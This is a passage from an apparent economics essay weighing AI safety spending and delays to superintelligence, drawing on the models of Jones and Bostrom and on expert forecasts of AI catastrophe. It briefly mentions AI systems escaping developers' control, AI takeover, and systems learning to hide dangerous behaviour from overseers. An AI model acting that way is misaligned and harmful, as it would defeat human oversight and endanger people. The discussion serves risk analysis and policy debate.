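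This is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. The estimate overstates the number of lives saved, because it assumes that an asteroid large enough to destroy one American city would kill everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still far below any official VSL.

Low spending does not show that asteroid defence is worth little. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do it. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very unlikely dangers and that countries may be waiting for others to pay. Both problems would probably be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the odds. Chevalier still says Jones's central message, that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, seems "incontrovertible".

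Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, suggests climate change as another parallel, since its trends are easier to predict. He estimates that 0.6% to 1.2% of American spending goes to preventing it. If governments treated AI like climate change, they would spend close to Jones's 1% minimum, but far less than 15.8%.

### Safety spending that leaves AI's progress unchanged

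Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, and that safety spending makes it less dangerous without delaying it. In his model, the only cost of safety is lost consumption. In a 2024 paper he weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction, but in the 2025 model he takes future income as given.

Lashkari doubts that the two decisions can be separated. He notes that most of the measures in a prominent 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers would also affect how AI develops. Jones's own suggestions raise the same difficulty. In the 2025 slides, he lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, as possible ways to reduce the risk. In an interview with Stanford's business school, described by Gilson (2026), he also proposes funding safety research with a tax on the specialized chips that run AI systems.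 Such a tax could itself slow AI development by making AI more expensive to build.

How much a slowdown would sacrifice depends on how soon the benefits would otherwise arrive. In the abstract of his 2026 paper, Jones argues that they may arrive slowly. Most work consists of many linked tasks, and growth speeds up only once machines can do nearly all of them. AI can do harm before then, because someone using it to break into a virology lab or the financial system has to find only one weak point. If the danger comes well before the benefits, a short delay sacrifices little.

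Chevalier adds that if only one country slows down, poorer countries, which have more to gain from fast growth, might respond by pushing ahead with riskier development. The country that slowed down would then lose some of AI's benefits and get less safety than it had planned for.

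## When precaution means delaying AI's benefits

Delaying AI, unlike spending money on safety, postpones AI's benefits. If those benefits include cures for diseases, some people will die before the cures arrive. They are part of the same living population that the delay is meant to protect, so a cost-benefit test has to count the deaths a delay would cause as well as those it would prevent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this argument in most detail. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped found longtermism, but in this paper he counts only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and a patient with that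 much to gain could reasonably accept a serious risk of dying in surgery.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

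(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the two limits would be 98.6% and 67%.

These figures treat a year of life in the 30th century as equal to a year of life now. To add discounting, let m0 be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). A life with a constant yearly chance m of ending is worth 1/(m + δ) discounted years, so launching now beats never launching when

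(1 − x) ÷ (m1 + δ) > 1 ÷ (m0 + δ)

which rearranges to

x < (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + δ)

This limit follows from the discounted model in Bostrom's Appendix B, though he does not state it. The next table gives the limit at several rates.

| δ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, now or never |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 93% |
| 1.5% | 61% |
| 3% (Nordhaus, at first) | 44% |
| 7% | 26% |

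The discount rate here is δ because the model counts years of life rather than money. The 7% row shows the result if an American agency applied its highest official rate directly to years of life.

In climate policy, a high discount rate favours waiting to act, because cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage much later. Launching a dangerous AI reverses that timing, because the chance of dying comes at once, while most of the reward is centuries of extra life, which a high rate makes almost worthless. A high rate therefore favours caution. If two people cared only about those now alive, the one with Stern's lower δ would accept more than twice the risk that the one with Nordhaus's δ would.

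The catastrophe in this model comes as soon as it possibly could, yet the choice of δ still changes the acceptable risk by a factor of almost four. A near-term catastrophe makes the discount rate unimportant only if the costs and benefits of precaution both come soon. Spending on safety research meets that condition reasonably well, at least if we count only the normal lifespans of people now alive, but delaying AI does not if AI might extend those lifespans by centuries.

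### How long to wait

Most people who want to slow AI down hope that researchers will use the extra time to make it safer, and few want to give it up forever. Bostrom models this progress by assuming that the risk of extinction at launch falls by a constant percentage each year. If the risk today is p0, the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−st), where s is the speed of safety progress. For a fall of 10% a year, s = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

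Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The expected number of discounted years of life is highest after a delay of

t = (1/s) × ln[p0 × (m0 + δ + s) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Differentiating Bostrom's expression for discounted life-years and setting the result to zero confirms the formula. The formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + δ + s).

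If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay with no discounting is 0.7 years, and the risk at launch is 18.6%. At a discount rate (δ) of 3%, the best delay is 2.6 years and the risk at launch is 15.1%. At 7%, the delay is 4.8 years and the risk is 12.1%. These are new calculations from the formula, and the first two delays match the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

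In the model, long delays are best mainly when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, so launching soon is best unless the risk is very high. With a 50% initial risk and no discounting, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

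### When a high discount rate favours speed

Bostrom also considers the case where life after a successful launch is better, not just longer. Impatience still reduces the value of distant centuries, which favours waiting, but it now also makes people want the better life to start soon. The table shows the best delay for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| δ | Life after launch is as good as now | Life after launch is twice as good |
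|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The entry for "twice as good" at 0% is a new calculation, and the rest are Bostrom's. A higher rate lengthens the delay in the middle column and shortens it in the last.

The improvement needed to reverse the effect follows from the same model. If life after launch is Q times as good as life before it, a higher δ brings the launch forward when

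s × (Q − 1) > m0 − m1

With safety progress of 10% a year, this holds once life is at least 23% better. With progress of 1% a year, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good. The reversal applies only to the length of the delay. If the choice is between launching now and never, a higher discount rate always lowers the acceptable risk, though never below 50% if life would be twice as good.

A government therefore can't tell whether its discount rate favors delay or speed until it decides how good life after superintelligence would be, and nobody has evidence on that. But the answer can matter only up to a limit. With a discount rate (δ) of 3% and progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34%, because waiting a little longer would improve the chance of reaching it.

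### How many people would die waiting

Bostrom's model greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant 2.5% chance of dying each year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual number is 62 million, or about 0.75%. The actual rate is lower because most people die in old age and many people alive today are young.

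Only deaths before the launch matter here, because Bostrom assumes that people who have merely grown older can be restored to youthful health. Suppose again that the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year. A year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves 164 million lives in expectation. In Bostrom's model, 205 million people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the delay also loses about 164 million lives in expectation. The gain and the loss are almost equal, which is why the best delay in the model is only a few months. With the actual number of deaths, the delay loses about 50 million lives and saves more than three times as many.

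Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in the formula affects the best delay much more than the discount rate does. With no discounting, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. At a discount rate (δ) of 3%, it rises from 2.6 years to nearly 14. The true delays would be slightly shorter than these revised figures, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

The acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice is also lower in the earlier example of a population in which everyone dies at 80, with equal numbers at every age. The average is still 40 remaining years, but the limit falls from 44% to 36% at a δ of 3%, and from 26% to 17% at 7%. With no discounting, it stays at 97% because only the average matters.

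The correction does not make every delay worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, a one-year delay has to remove about two-thirds of it, a reduction of about 1 in 150, to make up for the people who die waiting. This assumes Bostrom is right about what they would have gained. The $10 billion of AI safety research in Shulman and Thornley's programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 65,000. People who think the risk is small can therefore support large research budgets and oppose a pause without contradicting themselves.

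The balance also differs greatly from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait and less to lose. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, he thinks the best date is earlier still. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, however, already has the low risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to bring. Waiting a few years would barely reduce that person's life expectancy and would make the eventual launch safer.

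### Pausing at the last stage

Safety research may also progress faster at some times than at others. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after the system becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

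In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. Bostrom also assumes a δ of 3%, a life twice as good after launch, and a mild decline in the value of extra years. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to pause before using the system widely, for about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and for 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

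Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If decision-makers could also shorten the five years before the system exists, their best choice in the same scenario with a 20% risk would be to skip all five and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier. This part of the advice relies on the same overstated death rate and assumes that safety research can make up for the lost years once the system arrives. The scenario's rates of progress are also illustrations rather than estimates.

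The case for some pause at that stage is stronger because it assumes only, plausibly, that people learn more from a real system than from guesses about it. In another version, developers do not know how dangerous the system is and run safety tests as they improve it. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, the tests double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In others, they shorten the wait. Tests help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

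### Weighing growth against extinction

AI might also make people much richer, and a delay would postpone that too. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs this gain against the risk of extinction. According to a summary by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, Jones's 2023 talk treats the decision as a choice of how many years to use AI, where each year makes people richer but adds to the chance that everyone dies.

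In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year of use. The planner maximizes the probability of survival multiplied by the wellbeing that people get from their final level of consumption:

e^(−0.01T) × u(c₀ × e^(0.1T))

Here T is the number of years of use and c₀ is consumption today. As people grow richer, they lose more by dying and gain less from another year of growth. The planner should stop when people value a year of life as much as ten years of consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six years of consumption.

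How quickly that value rises from six to ten depends on η. The table gives the results of solving the model.

| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

If η is 1, wellbeing can rise without limit as people grow richer, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for enormous wealth. If η is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, so people soon have too much to lose for the planner to take that risk.

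This version of Jones's model has no discount rate, but the dispute over η still matters. A higher η usually weakened the case for precaution in the climate debate, whereas here it strengthens that case because it reduces the value of the wealth people would be risking their lives for.

If the yearly risk is above about 1.7% (the growth rate divided by six), the planner should not use AI at all, whatever the value of η.

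Jones reaches a different conclusion if AI also helps people live longer. Extra consumption loses value quickly as people grow richer, but an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. According to Bostrom's description of Jones's results, lower mortality greatly increases the total risk the planner should tolerate. Under Bostrom's own formula, if AI halved a yearly death rate of 1% and δ were also 1%, people could accept a risk of 0.5 ÷ (1 + 1), or 25%, even if they became no richer. At an η of 2 or more, most of the case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends on medicine rather than economic growth.

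Jones's planner can stop using AI, but in his basic model a pause does not make AI safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had prevented the code from finding the best pause overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

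### Would superintelligence extend life by centuries?

The results depend heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative. It leaves out any reduction in accidents, infections and suicide among the young, and more exotic possibilities such as copying minds into computers. He points out that even 20 extra years would justify a fairly high risk if the only alternative were never to launch.

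The best delay is more sensitive to the assumed gain in life expectancy. If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 rather than 1,400, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of almost 11 years instead of eight months. Both results assume no discounting and a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. This is a new calculation that uses the high death rate Bostrom assumes, so it is separate from the correction above.

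Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 77%. Nine people in ten would then face the risk of extinction for no gain in lifespan. He discusses how the best launch date varies with age and wealth, but sets aside the question of who would share the benefits.

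Medicine might also make progress without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, or even a firm expectation of one, would justify a much longer wait. In one scenario, the system is ready now and the risk starts at 50%. If ordinary medicine had already cut mortality to the level expected after launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a δ of 3%, and to almost 15 years at 1.5%. Few people would then die waiting, and the main reason to hurry would be impatience for a better life. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. Narrower AI systems might help find one, which would provide part of the benefit without the main danger.

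### What people want besides more years

A life of 1,400 years may not be worth 35 times as much as a life of 40. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom acknowledges this and adds a version of his model in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He takes the rate of decline from studies in which people compared ordinary lifespans.

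This makes the model's recommendations only moderately more cautious. If life after launch is twice as good, δ is 3% and a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the recommendation changes from immediate launch to a 1.1-year delay. Applying the same decline to the now-or-never choice, with no gain in quality, lowers the limit from 97% to 93% without discounting and from 44% to 35% with a 3% discount rate. The studies measured choices between lifespans that people can imagine, so they are weak evidence about the value of a person's ninth century of life.

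People also care about others, so a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time left, so the two kinds of concern may roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but many people also want their families, their countries and humanity to continue after they die.

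The mathematician Haggstrom raises this objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He cares about future generations, and he points out that Bostrom's calculation gives that concern no weight even when living people hold it. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and people who have never considered the question might change their minds. But cost-benefit analysis normally takes people's preferences as they are, including when it values a statistical life. An analyst who counts years of life instead has abandoned the method that made the argument for safety spending acceptable to governments.

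Even a modest wish for humanity to survive would greatly lengthen the optimal delay in the model. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for everyone who might come later. In the example with a 20% risk and no discounting, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%. This calculation uses Bostrom's high death rate, so the real sacrifice would be smaller.

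Bostrom has told critics online that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth examining separately. He also argues that governments act more like servants of their current citizens than like neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live. Both points are fair, but a government can put its own citizens first and still regard the end of their country as a loss to them.

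Another objection comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of extinction could also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simplest model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with centuries of life for the rest. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous. Bostrom answers that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people on purpose may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies are sound, but they also count against using life expectancy alone to choose a launch date.

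Haggstrom also objects on grounds of consent. A patient decides whether to have risky surgery, but a company or government that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree first, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, which weakens its comparison with surgery, particularly because the young and healthy would be taking a risk that mainly benefits the old and sick.

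### From a launch date to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy. His models assume that someone can choose the launch date. In practice no one controls that date, and an attempt to slow AI down may have effects the models leave out. A pause that came too early might use up public support before that support was most needed. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

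These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its head start for extra safety work, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. By his estimate, that also limits it to a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban could cover the military too, but it would need strict enforcement and might prove hard to lift. He thinks a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs would be more practical, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

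Haggstrom objects to a different passage, in which Bostrom says he will adopt the person-affecting view and leave other views for later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the policies his calculations favour. He also worries that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will read the paper as support for pressing ahead. But the paper's formulas give weaker support for hurrying than its language suggests. With realistic death rates, they favour waiting a decade or more if the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. If the risk is 1%, they favour no delay at that rate of progress. Choosing between those policies requires estimates of how dangerous AI is and how quickly research is making it safer.

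## How soon and how likely: the estimates that replace the discount rate

Critics can object that the AI argument replaces one disputed number, the discount rate, with three others that are also disputed: when a catastrophe might happen, how likely it is, and how much a given budget would lower the risk. Over ten years, moving from Stern's 1.4% to the highest official American rate changes the value of prevention by a factor of 1.7, whereas informed people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of several hundred.

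### When capable AI might arrive

The firmest evidence on timing concerns what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

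Those tasks have answers that are easy to check, and models do less well where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the same update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

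AI is also speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of this inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

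Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Researchers were already divided on this in 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

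Forecasts of human-level AI vary. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel.

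The difference between 2028 and 2040 matters less in a cost-benefit test than it appears to. Delaying a catastrophe from 2028 to 2040 lowers the present value of preventing it by 15% at Stern's rate, 30% at 3% and 56% at 7%.

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

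Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though this measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although the tasks had become harder by then.

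### From capable AI to catastrophe

Highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe at once, decades later or never, so none of these dates is a forecast of disaster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. That is a good reason to expect delays in economic growth and in any harm that depends on widespread use. It is less reason to expect delays in harm from a system that escapes its developers' control, or from a small group that uses AI to make a weapon, since neither has to wait for businesses to reorganize.

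The newest expert forecasts separate the two questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table combines the experts' median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with figures from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last row gives the median forecast of four leading AI models, which answered a similar question in September.

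| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert sees only a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. Someone who agrees with Legg about timing can therefore still think disaster in the next few years is very unlikely.

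These forecasts also cast some doubt on step 2 of the argument, that a substantial share of the risk falls within the next few decades. The experts' medians, with no assumption about progress, put about 6% of this century's risk by 2030, another 34% by 2050 and 60% after that. The 40% that falls by 2050 is a substantial share, but most of the risk comes after the period in which a test that counts only people now alive gives strong results.

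Under the same schedule, the discount rate still matters, but far less than it does for a benefit a century away. If the risk is spread evenly within each of the three periods and every death counts equally, then by this report's own calculation, removing all of the risk is worth 64% of its undiscounted value at Stern's rate, 43% at 3% and 22% at 7%. The highest of these values is 2.9 times the lowest.

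### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a survey of 272 international experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That is at least 30 times the other panel's 0.3%, but the survey's examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be about 1 in 8,000 people alive, and a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also thought smaller harms were much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

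Many economists have relied on an older figure of 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of people who had published AI research. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the survey asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. The question set no deadline and included outcomes that people would survive. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% on a similar question, probably in large part because people who attend such events are already worried.

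Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked the question in four ways, three of which produced a median of 5% and the fourth a median of 10%. This answers the concern that a single wording produced the result, but it doesn't show whether people who rarely think about extinction can give meaningful probabilities for it.

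Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers the more open question of what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not the main concern. In the same survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the opposite, according to Tech Brew (2025). Neither result contradicts a 5% estimate, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation and expect AI to do more good than harm while still seeing a 5% chance of disaster.

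Opinion may have become more pessimistic since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. However, this policy preference doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Some prominent researchers give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human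 extinction warning*, 2026). Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in November quoted Christiano as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists still higher estimates, including a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it isn't directly comparable to an estimate that allows for both. People who expect AI to be dangerous are also more likely to study its risks professionally. Their judgments deserve attention because they know the systems well, but those judgments are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

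#### The case for a risk near zero

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute also reported a similar pattern in a 2022 tournament, where the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

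The basic case for a low estimate is simple. Killing even a tenth of humanity is extremely hard, and no technology has done it. Several safeguards would probably have to fail in succession, and some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. If AI remains a tool that people supervise, most routes to extinction disappear.

Todd's scoring gives less reason to trust the superforecasters on the last point, because they have been the worst at predicting how quickly AI would improve. It does not show that they are wrong about how dangerous capable AI would be. Smaller disasters might also fail to serve as warnings if systems learned to hide dangerous behaviour, or if AI progressed too quickly for governments to respond.

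In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects instead that no data support any of these probabilities and that a figure such as 10% lends false authority to a guess. This is a fair criticism of the estimates' precision, but the lack of data also means that nobody can establish a risk as low as one in a million.

### Does spending lower the risk?

There is even less evidence on effectiveness. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model misbehave less often, but they can't convert the result into a change in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a programme succeeded, no one could count the catastrophes it had prevented.

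Economists have therefore had to guess how much safety spending would reduce the risk. In a rough preliminary calculation, Jones suggests that spending 1% more on safety would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its existing level, though he puts a question mark beside the number. His simulations randomly vary the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, from 0% to 99%. The wide range fairly reflects how little is known about this effect, but averaging over it does not provide the missing evidence.

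The survey of 272 experts offers some indirect evidence. When the experts imagined that governments and companies had adopted "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. They evidently believe precautions work. But their answers are opinions rather than observations, and can't be used to estimate what another billion dollars would achieve, because the survey didn't specify what the mitigations would cost.

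Better forecasts might help. AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask them how the risk would change under different policies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining problems. They are hard to check because only one policy is tried. If a government funds a programme and no catastrophe follows, the programme may have worked, or there may never have been much danger.

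A near danger strengthens the argument on discounting, but it also leaves less time for spending to reduce the risk. Suppose a government spreads $10 billion evenly over ten years and the danger arrives after three. At a 7% discount rate, preventing a catastrophe then is worth 1.6 times as much as preventing one after ten years, but the government has spent only $3 billion. If the effect is proportional to the money spent by then, the programme prevents only 30% as much risk, and its total benefit falls by about half. The government could spend faster, but experienced researchers take time to train.

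### Evidence and moral choice

Disputes about AI risk respond to evidence in a way that disputes about δ do not, since no observation could show how much a person born in 2100 ought to count. METR's tests, for example, led Davidson to revise his expectations within days. The expert panel's answers indicate that if AI progress by 2030 proves rapid, its median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 should be 5% instead of 2%.

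Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reviews studies of forecasting and finds that accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were close to chance after five years, although Tarsney notes that they were still significantly better. We therefore have more reason to trust a forecast for 2035 than Nordhaus's or Stern's estimates of damage after 2200.

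Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe has nevertheless been hard to resolve. In the 22-person study, neither side moved much towards the other after weeks of discussion. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the most informative to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, Shulman and Thornley suggest relying on near misses, statistical models and trends. There were nuclear near misses during the Cold War, but for AI they rely mainly on trends in capability, which provide little evidence about whether capable systems will be safe.

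The wording of a question can distort the result. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but presented their answers as probabilities of the progress itself. It corrected its report after a reader pointed out the difference.

Some of the remaining choices are not factual. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent put the risk at 5%, while the mean across respondents was 16.2%. Using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the estimated benefit of eliminating the risk, which is about the same effect as lowering the discount rate from 7% to 1.4% on the panel's schedule. Further polling would not settle which of the two figures to use.

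The disagreement about discount rates has also narrowed more than the disagreement about AI. Most of the economists surveyed in 2018 could accept a rate of 2%, whereas no estimate of AI risk has similar support.

### Is it enough to pass a threshold?

Shulman and Thornley argue that their conclusions do not need accurate probabilities, because it often suffices "that the risks exceed some low value". The next table tests this argument on the $10 billion of AI research in their programme, which breaks even if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 1 in 65,000. Each row converts a forecast into a constant risk per decade and adjusts the break-even risk reduction for the number of deaths. The calculation assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone in the first and last rows, and a tenth of people in the others.

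| Source of the probability | Risk per decade | Share of the risk the research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10% | 0.009% |
| Four AI models, by 2050 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
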